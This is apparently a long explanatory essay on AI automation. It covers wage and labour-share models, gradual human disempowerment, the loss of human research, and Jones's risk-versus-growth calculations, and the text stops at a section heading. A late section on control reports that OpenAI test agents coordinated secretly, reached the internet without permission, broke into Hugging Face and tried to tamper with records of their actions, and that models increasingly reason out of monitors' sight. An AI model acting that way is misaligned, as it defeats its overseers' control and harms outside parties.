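Most people live mainly on wages. If machines could do every task, most income would go to whoever owned the machines, and people without property would depend on what the owners or the state gave them. Qatar's citizens already receive part of their country's income whether or not they work. Wages might still rise for a long time before machines could do every task.

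### Wages on the way to the last task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the building of new capital, such as computers and robots. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. In the model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. As in the weak-link formula, sigma is below 1.

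Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also pushes workers into those tasks, where they compete with one another for fewer kinds of work. More capital helps workers because it makes people scarce compared with machines. A worker earns more than a machine that does the same amount of work only while

K/L > a/(1 − a)

where K/L is capital per worker, counted in machines that can each replace one worker on an automated task, and a is the share of tasks that machines can do. The right-hand side is 1 when machines can do half of all tasks, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. If capital per worker is lower than that, some people have to do work that machines also do, for the same pay as a machine. Korinek and Suh call this a wage collapse. Wages don't fall to zero, but they fall to the level of an economy with no machines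 at all.

The simulations begin with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers earning 66 percent of income. With the same starting values and a sigma of 0.5, the model's equations give these results:

| Tasks that machines can do | Capital per worker | Wage (start = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 percent | Starting level | 1 | 66 percent |
| 95 percent | Starting level | 0.36 | 18 percent |
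| 95 percent | 10 times as much | 1.8 | 11 percent |
| 95 percent | 50 times as much | 22 | 39 percent |
| 99 percent | 50 times as much | 1.9 | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 times as much | 0.36 | 0.4 percent |

Workers can therefore do very well when machines do 95 percent of tasks, because each new machine makes the remaining human work more valuable. They can do badly when machines do all tasks, because new machines can then operate without human work. Even at 95 percent, workers do well only if there is enough capital. If automation got that far before anyone had built more machines, wages would fall by almost two thirds.

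In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for ever if complex tasks never run out and automation is not too fast. Capital eventually grows by 18 percent a year, and wages collapse if the automation rate is higher than that. In the business-as-usual case, the automation rate is 1 percent and wages would grow by 2 percent a year. Wages would grow fastest, by 18 percent a year, at an automation rate of 9 percent, and by only 2 percent again at an automation rate of 17 percent.

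No large economy has increased its capital by 18 percent a year for long. If capital could grow only as fast as South Korea's did at its peak, about 13 percent a year, any automation rate above 13 percent would make wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh also simulate what happens when the tasks do run out. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again. A sudden fall in wages would therefore not prove that full automation was near.

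Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When minerals or land receive a tenth of all income, capital eventually stops growing and wages collapse even if complex tasks never run out. Automated research has the opposite effect, because better technology can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so they can't say which would be stronger.

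### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but expects labour's share of income to shrink towards zero. He assumes that enough computing power could do any work, with robots for the physical part. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Machines eventually do all the work that growth requires. People may keep less essential work, such as hospitality or live performance, but the same limit applies to their pay.

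Labour's share of income shrinks because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't. The share is 50 percent when income from computing power equals total wages, and falls to 1 percent when that income is 99 times total wages, even if nobody's pay has been cut.

Labour's share of income could take a long time to fall. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. On the lower estimate, 4 billion workers are equivalent to 4 × 10^25 operations per second. Computing capacity would have to grow 400,000-fold, to ten times the workers' equivalent, before the labour share fell to about 9 percent. The share would fall sooner if AI could do the same work with much less computing power than a brain. But if the saving were equal for every task, it would not reduce wages, because each unit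 of computing power would also produce more.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn more there. But he compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all, and today's workers already depend on machines. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" if the starting point is today's partly automated economy.

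Restrepo's guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because both put the lowest wage at the level of an economy without machines, which is 64 percent below the starting wage in the table. In practice, wages could fall even lower, because the zone without AI would need land and energy that AI companies also want to buy. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work was worth.

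A guarantee about total wages also doesn't guarantee any one worker's wage. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if computing power is scarce, because firms can then automate only gradually. If firms are instead waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough could suddenly cut some workers' pay, while those whose tasks machines still can't do earn large premiums.

Other economists doubt that labour's share will vanish. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers can keep a fixed share of income if machines can never do some essential physical task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people "will indeed be missed" because somebody has to check what AI produces. Both papers give reasons to think the last tasks will be hard to automate, but neither shows that workers would keep their share if machines could do those tasks too.

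### The labour share and young workers in 2026

The US labour share has fallen to a record low, as the models would predict, but most of the fall came before modern AI. The share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and the records go back to 1947, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

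*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the Bureau's measure has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were gone before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Older kinds of automation may have caused some of that fall, but so may foreign competition or the growing market power of large companies.

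Korinek doesn't claim that AI is responsible. "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet," he says in Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). He now leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, and Restrepo sits on the company's Economic Advisory Council.

Effects on young workers could appear sooner, because beginners often do the simpler tasks in an occupation. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, says that AI has displaced relatively few workers so far but may already be replacing some younger, less experienced ones. Studies from three countries give mixed evidence:

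- **United States:** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.
- **France:** Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no clear fall in the total number of people employed.
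- **Canada:** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains part of the decline in youth hiring. The American and French results are consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners before dismissing anyone. None of the three can show whether the young people who missed out will find other work at similar pay, which matters most for testing the models.

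### How people could lose political power

Work gives people influence as well as income. A strike can hurt an employer who needs the strikers, and a government that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this influence bit by bit, without any sudden AI takeover. They think the loss could become permanent and even lead to human extinction. Their argument has six main steps, each with a weak point:

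1. **States and firms serve people partly because they need them.** For example, the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. But democracies also support pensioners, who mostly don't work, and landowners who depended entirely on serfs still treated them badly. Need is only part of the explanation.

2. **Competition pushes firms and states to replace people.** A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide. However, a law that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage within a country. Competition between countries is harder to stop, because no government can make laws for its rivals.

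3. **Households lose their hold on the economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output. If wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and AI companies may outbid them for land and energy. But people can also spend income from property or payments. If a few people own all the machines, the economy still serves human wants, though mostly theirs, unless they leave the spending decisions to AI as well.

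4. **Governments stop needing their citizens' taxes.** Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway is a counterexample, since it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and a country with weaker institutions might not do as well.

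5. **Machines replace soldiers and police.** Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could remove this check long before full automation. But governments don't have to automate these jobs completely. Few people work in the armed forces, so keeping them there would cost the economy little, though it might put the country at a military disadvantage.

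6. **The losses reinforce one another until nobody can reverse them.** AI companies could use their profits to influence laws, which would raise their profits further. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Voters may well interrupt it. Reuters reports that the US midterm elections in November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out.

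Rentier states are better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would become poor. The Gulf monarchies show that a government can pay its citizens well and still give them little say. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, overstates the case when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

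People may not notice the loss while their wages are rising. In the table's case of 95 percent automation with ten times the capital, workers earn 1.8 times the starting wage but only 11 percent of national income. A government that taxed all income at the same rate would then get only about a ninth of its revenue from wages.

### Ways to share the income and keep the power

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving "a small sliver" of the fast-growing output to workers whose labour loses value. The share needed depends on timing. In Korinek and Suh's model, if wages collapse before anyone has built more capital, restoring them to their starting level takes 32 percent of output. With 50 times as much capital per worker, it takes less than 1 percent. Compensation therefore takes the largest share of output early on, while workers still have the influence to demand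 it, and they may have lost that influence by the time the share is small.

**Taxes on capital.** A government can replace lost wage taxes by taxing AI companies' profits or the use of AI. These taxes are meant to raise money, not to slow automation. *Position* argues that they must become law before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A national parliament could pass them on its own, but companies can move profits and data centres abroad, so the countries that host most of them would have to agree on a minimum rate. A tax on sales of AI services to local customers would need less international agreement, because a company can't move its customers. Kulveit and colleagues see taxes on AI revenue mostly as a stopgap, because companies will try harder to avoid them as the sums grow.

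**Universal payments.** Restrepo suggests a universal income, paid to everyone whether or not they work. The payments would have to be ready before wages fall, which could happen within three years if full automation takes five. In a rich country, voters and legislators would have to agree to higher taxes on the owners of capital. A poor country with no AI industry would have little to tax if its workers lost their jobs to AI services from abroad, so foreign governments would have to agree to pay people who can't vote for them. Payments can also make citizens more dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, because a government that pays everyone's income can threaten to stop.

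**Public ownership.** A public fund could own shares in AI and robot companies and pay the dividends to citizens. Restrepo similarly suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land. The fund should buy its shares before investors expect full automation, because after that the price will include most of the future profits. Parliament would have to agree to spend or borrow the money now. Taking shares without paying would require a law that the courts would uphold, and the owners would probably oppose it.

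Owning shares may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A fund that held only today's leading companies could decline in the same way, so it would have to keep buying into new ones. Giving shares directly to citizens would make them less dependent on the government, but some people would sell their shares and later have no income.

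Democracies already let retired and unemployed people vote, so the right to vote doesn't depend on working. It is harder to ensure that votes still decide what the government does when it no longer needs most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for each person's interests, and rules that keep AI-written laws understandable. A constitution could also require human officers who are allowed to refuse illegal orders.

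Such protections have to be in place before AI can run the police and the army, and that point may come decades before machines can do every task. Changing a constitution usually takes more than a simple majority in parliament, and the armed forces would have to accept the limits too. Rival countries might also have to adopt similar limits, or each would fear that the others' fully automated armies would be stronger. Taxes, payments and public funds depend on these protections, because a government that no longer answered to voters could cancel the payments and keep the funds' dividends.

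## What is lost if people stop doing research

People value research for its results, for the human understanding of those results, and for the activity itself. A new drug is a result, knowing why it works is understanding, and the years spent finding it are the activity. Full automation would supply results, probably far more of them than people could. But no one would have to understand those results, and people would no longer be needed to do the research.

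### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding its proof. The first version of the proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, which the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who read a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish. To be sure of the result without reading the proof, mathematicians only have to trust the checker and read the final statement to make sure it is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier.

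Five days after the release, a version with 76,000 lines appeared, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At the same pace, a person could read this version in about 13 working days, which makes it practical for experts to look for the steps that matter. But a reader can agree with every line of a formal proof and still not see why it works.

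If AI does the research, people can regain some of the understanding they lose by studying its results and explaining them to each other. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts have gone through and understood an AI proof in quantum computing theory. They can teach its ideas and try them on other problems.

Shortening a proof does not always make it possible for people to understand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check almost 2,000 cases and proved that four colours are enough for any map. Another team later cut the number of cases to 633, and in 2005 a proof checker confirmed the theorem. This work removed doubts about errors without producing an argument that a person could follow unaided. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had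 mainly been about people's desire to understand, rather than about errors.

The mathematician Emily Riehl similarly says in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* that an oracle sorting true theorems from false ones would not satisfy mathematicians. Philosophers disagree about what else mathematicians want. Boston Review lists several accounts of mathematical understanding, including the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof and the ability to carry out such reasoning successfully. Abilities are the easiest to test, because you can give someone who has studied the proof a slightly different problem and see whether they can solve it.

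An AI proof may also disappoint simply because it doesn't answer the question most experts care about. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians aren't learning much from OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* (Klainerman, 2026) gives one reason. The AI solved a version in which an artificial force stirs the fluid. The official wording allowed this, but most experts cared about a fluid left to itself, and even a perfect explanation of the AI's proof would not answer that question.

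AI can also help people understand. The mathematician Steven Strogatz uses it as a tutor, and Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says it has helped him better understand ideas that interest him. So automation doesn't have to reduce understanding, but it removes a reason to acquire it, because until recently somebody usually had to understand a problem quite well to solve it. Once machines solve the problems, people have to seek understanding for its own sake, and someone has to pay for the time they spend on it.

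### Producing more and understanding less

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, expect a similar problem throughout science. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warn that scientists may "produce more but understand less" and not notice. They describe three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand something because an AI predicts it well.
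- They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
- They may treat AI as having no point of view, although its training data and its designers give it one.

Later evidence supports the worry about a narrower range of hypotheses. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent smaller. The comparison can't show that AI caused either difference, since productive scientists may take up new tools first. Most of the papers also predate AI agents, which can work on questions without large data sets.

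Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested the illusion of understanding more directly, in an experiment with nearly a thousand school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on mathematics practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam where no one had a chatbot. They didn't think they had learned less. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. Researchers are more experienced, but they could also mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding.

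Fully automated research could produce a field that no person understands, which has rarely happened before. One answer to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always relied on things they don't personally understand, but somebody else has usually understood them. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing much optics, but other people do know optics and can say when the microscope is misleading.

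### Grief, achievement and games

OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, as saying, "They have annihilated my field of research." Strogatz, also a mathematician, told Thompson that he had cried too, though he has days of exhilaration as well. In a radio interview quoted in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), he says that many in his profession are asking, "What is the point?" He explained his own grief to Thompson with a letter in which Archimedes predicts that later discoverers will add to his theorems. The letter seems to Strogatz to be written to people like him. Mathematicians who prove theorems take part in a shared search that is more than 2,000 years old, and AI could end people's part in it even if all its proofs are correct.

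Strogatz knows that people deride mathematicians as a guild protecting itself. Some of their distress is surely about status, jobs and the conduct of AI companies, and those complaints might fade as a new generation grows up with different expectations. The loss of doing mathematics itself is harder to dismiss. Taipei Times (2026) reports that doctoral student Kirwin Hampshire confessed to a "spiritual crisis" because mathematicians were becoming spectators. *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, suggests that nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying.

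Klainerman is more hopeful. He argues that AI finds needles in haystacks that people have built, and that choosing which haystacks to build is "the more interesting half" of the work. He wrote this two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, when he thought AI's most striking results were all examples found by searching. AI's results no longer fit that description. In the LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's. His point about choosing questions has held up better, since agents still judge research directions badly. This can reassure a student starting now, but full automation would include choosing the questions too.

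In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks paid work makes most people's lives worse. But he worries that automation cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. A good outcome is a person's achievement only if their own effort and skill bring it about. Someone who receives a cure from a machine benefits from it but hasn't achieved anything.

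Danaher considers two ways out. People could merge with machines to stay useful, or they could stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits. He prefers the second, and draws on Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to use a club. The goal is trivial, yet the golfer can develop skill, make friends and do something difficult.

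In Suits's imagined utopia, computers already hold the answer to every scientific question, but a scientist called William Seeker wants to find the answers himself. He is like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solution. He keeps the difficulty and the pleasure of discovery, but he can't be the first to know anything, and nobody needs what he finds.

Whether Danaher's answer is good enough depends on why a person does research. Someone who loves struggling with a hard problem could be nearly as happy in Seeker's position, but Strogatz could not if he does research to add something that later mathematicians will need. A community could agree to ignore the machines and build on one another's work, as chess players build on old games, but its members would know that the answers were available.

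### Whether AI could replace economists, and whether it should

Jason Furman led the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. In October 2026, he told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that if he ran the council again and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. After many former colleagues objected, he explained why in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026). The council had about 35 staff, and he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did.

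Furman treats this as a claim about what AI *could* do. He considers whether it *should* replace people a different and more important question, because the answer depends on what the council ought to do in future, not on how to reproduce its past work.

His evidence for the first claim is strong but personal. He thinks AI, directed by senior economists, could do 95 percent of his own first job at the council in the 1990s. The rest included errands such as fetching a new tie for his boss, Joseph Stiglitz. The chair's job is safer because it consists mostly of meetings, speeches and testimony. Furman has also built a system that writes economics papers. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman, 2026), he describes giving it one sentence, then teaching a class and having lunch while it worked for three hours.

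Claudia Sahm, who once worked for Furman, replied that he had put tasks before the council's mission. 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese account of her argument, describes that mission as stopping bad ideas. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo, as a council staffer, against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm found that junior staff were often the best at noticing that something was wrong, because they had not yet absorbed every doctrine of economics. She thinks AI models tend not to object. Developers may be able to fix that, so her point is a better argument against relying on today's models than against automation in general.

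In her argument about training, she listed what Furman's staff went on to do, such as founding the Yale Budget Lab and running economic policy at the Treasury (Irwin, 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*). Furman shares her concern and warns that AI's greatest risk may be that it undermines the way people learn the jobs that remain (ПРАЙМ, 2026, *Бывший экономист Белого дома Фурман предрек замену экономистов на ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report). He says he would not be the person he is today without the work that AI could now do.

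Goldsmith-Pinkham divides knowledge work into production, verification and judgement. AI has made production much easier, but people still have to check whether the output is correct and decide whether it is what they wanted. Many of them learned to do this by producing such work themselves, so if people stop doing research, fewer may learn to check and judge it.

Employers have little reason to solve this problem alone. The council pays to train a young economist, but the Treasury or a university gets much of the benefit. An economist interviewed by the Richmond Fed (2026) says AI helps him do more research but is displacing his graduate students: "I don't need them anymore." Such decisions can make sense for the people who make them and still leave the profession short of experts 20 years later.

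The severity of the shortage depends on when full automation arrives. If machines could do all computer work by 2030, they would take over before today's students became senior economists. If that took until 2057, the world would need at least one more generation of people who could judge the machines' work. Since nobody knows the date, training people now guards against the possibility that it comes late. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes residencies in which learning is the job. Public money helps pay for medical residencies in the United States, and the proposed residencies would probably need it too.

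The economics profession may not shrink in the meantime. Casey Mulligan, an economist who built AI tools at two federal offices, wrote in a public post that faster and better research raised demand so much that the offices needed more economists. That can continue only while the extra economists have something useful to do.

### Other people's claims

Researchers also spend much of their time on tasks they would happily hand over, such as cleaning data and formatting references. Automating these would leave more time for the work they enjoy. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks are only drudgery. Furman's short memos would look like good candidates for automation, but writing them helped to make him an economist. Archer (2026) says that nothing in his work from 1993 is even vaguely relevant today, and that what mattered was learning to read the literature and investigate a hypothesis.

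People still play chess, although computers have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s. A podcast from the think tank EIG gives the older example of player pianos, which have existed for 130 years, though many people still prefer to hear a pianist. These cases show that an activity can survive when machines do it better, but they fit research less well. Chess and music have audiences who want to watch a person, while most people who use a research result don't care who found it. Research might survive as a pastime, with far fewer professionals.

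Most people have never done research anyway. UNESCO's *Science Report* (2021) counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or roughly one person in 860. AI has let some of the others take part, though it made Duminil-Copin feel shut out of mathematics. Thompson describes Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

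Patients have the strongest claim to faster research. Someone with a fatal disease such as idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis may not live long enough to benefit from a delayed drug, and a researcher's satisfaction is a poor reason to make them wait. Even theHigherGeometer (2026), who objects to how OpenAI handled the Navier–Stokes problem, would rather see the computing power go to medicine or the environment.

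### Keeping some research human

A preference for human inquiry is a good reason to let people do research, and perhaps to pay them for it, but a much weaker reason to stop others from using machines. A mathematician can prove a theorem unaided while AI searches for new drugs. A ban on automated research would deny patients those drugs to protect an activity the mathematician could have continued without the ban.

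Leaving the choice to individuals may not be enough, though. A young researcher who works without AI will publish less than rivals who use it and may never get a post. Protecting human research therefore takes money or rules within the profession, such as grants for work done without AI, university posts that reward explanation, or journals that require proofs people can follow. Mathematicians and AI companies could also agree to leave certain problems to people for some years.

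Reserving problems for people makes most sense where nobody urgently needs the answer. A ten-year delay in proving a theorem in pure mathematics would usually harm very few people, but many people could die if a cure were delayed that long. Some fields would need both human and machine research. In medicine, for example, machines could look for drugs while people study why the drugs work. A funder would have to justify the human research by the understanding and training it provides, because the machines would find the drugs without it.

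A society also has to be honest about why it funds human research. It can do so because people value doing research and understanding what they find, without pretending that their results are better than those of computers. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines that people like Seeker can't bear to think their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, come to see the computers as enemies of humanity, and finally outlaw them.

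## Deciding how fast to go

Faster automation brings cures and higher incomes sooner, but it may raise the chance of an irreversible disaster, and it gives workers less time to adjust. Economists have calculated both trade-offs, and their answers depend heavily on a few assumptions.

### How much risk greater wealth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. To compare lives with income, he starts from the value Americans place on avoiding small risks of death, which implies that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 per year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

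A simplified illustration shows how the calculation works. Suppose AI will either kill everyone or permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold, and that without AI consumption stays the same. Let c be consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and let being dead have a utility of zero. If each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, utility is logarithmic:

u(c) = 6 + ln c

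The 6 makes a year of life today worth six years' consumption. A tenfold rise in consumption lifts utility from 6 to 8.30. The gamble breaks even at the risk p for which

(1 − p) × 8.30 = 6

which gives a p of about 28 percent.

Extra income may lose its value faster than this. Economists measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, each doubling of consumption helps only half as much as the one before, and utility is

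u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Utility today is still 6, but a tenfold rise lifts it only to 6.9, so the break-even risk falls to 13 percent. Utility can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent.

The value of longer lives has no such limit. If future years count as much as present ones, doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a 50 percent risk of extinction, even if nobody gets richer. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long a person can expect to live.

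### Jones's own results

Jones's fuller model assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and that 1 percent of people die each year. Using AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| What AI delivers if it goes well | Risk aversion close to 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 35 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
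| Infinite consumption at once | 93 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate | 57 percent | 29 percent | 26.5 percent |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1 percent in Jones's model, compared with about 14 percent in the illustration. The risk is lower in Jones's model because ordinary growth would make people richer anyway, providing half of the possible gain.

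In a simpler model by Jones, the danger builds up over time, with each year of AI-driven growth raising consumption by 10 percent and carrying a 1 percent risk of extinction. People should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so they should eventually stop. With logarithmic utility, they would continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having become 57 percent richer and run a 4 percent risk.

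If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio would be five, already less than six, and people should stop immediately under either assumption. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Since such a small change reverses the answer, a government can't use the model to decide whether to proceed unless somebody can measure the risk much better.

People with different incomes would also accept different risks. In the illustration with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a 26 percent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6 percent. But they can't choose separately, because extinction would kill them both.

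Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, and by their values every limit in the table is too high.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of an AI disaster, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because a disaster would destroy a very long future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. That second result compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could safely develop the same life-extending medicine 20 years later, most future generations would live longer anyway and would have little reason to want the risk taken.

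### Harm can arrive before growth does

According to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk about Jones and Tonetti's work, weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality and existential risk. But Charles Jones has since argued that weak links may speed up the harms even as they slow the benefits. An attacker needs to damage only one essential task, while rapid growth requires machines to take over nearly all of them.

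In the weak-link formula, output falls much more when one task becomes less productive than it rises when the task improves by the same factor. In an economy with 20 equally important tasks and a sigma of 0.5, making one task ten times as productive raises output by 5 percent, while making it a tenth as productive lowers output by 31 percent. At a sigma of 0.3, the gain is 2 percent and the loss is 65 percent.

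Jones's favourite example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a $25 rubber seal failed. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) reports, Jones says that AI can already do, or will be able to do within five years, anything the best software engineer can do on a computer, and that attacks on the electric grid and the financial system are therefore a real worry. Neither attack would require robots, so someone who expects full automation in 2063 could still have good reason to worry about AI in 2027.

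The formula exaggerates the damage from a short failure, since hospitals have generators and banks keep backups. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep up with attack better in computing than in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Extra time is therefore most valuable where defence depends on physical work.

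Governments could also pay for more safety research. In slides from May 2026, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. For a risk spread over two decades, that would justify spending up to 5 percent of US output a year if the money removed the whole risk, or about 0.5 percent if it removed only a tenth. Even the lower figure is more than the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify. He doesn't expect AI companies to spend enough by themselves, because most of the people they put at risk don't work for them.

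### The evidence on control in 2026

Nobody knows what probability to use in Jones's model, but events in 2026 show that developers have imperfect control over their systems. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision shows that tests can stop a release, but also that a leading company can build a very capable model before discovering that it doesn't behave well enough.

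Some failures during testing affected real systems. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace this monitoring.

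This is stronger evidence that AI can get past the limits people set than that it would try to harm them. It is worrying that the agents ignored the boundaries of their hacking tests and that the barriers around the tests failed. Their skill at hacking is unsurprising, since that is what they were being tested on. We can't tell from this evidence whether the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. In Jones's table, with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, greater wealth alone would justify the lower risk but not the higher one.

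### Why automated AI research worries people more than automated chemistry

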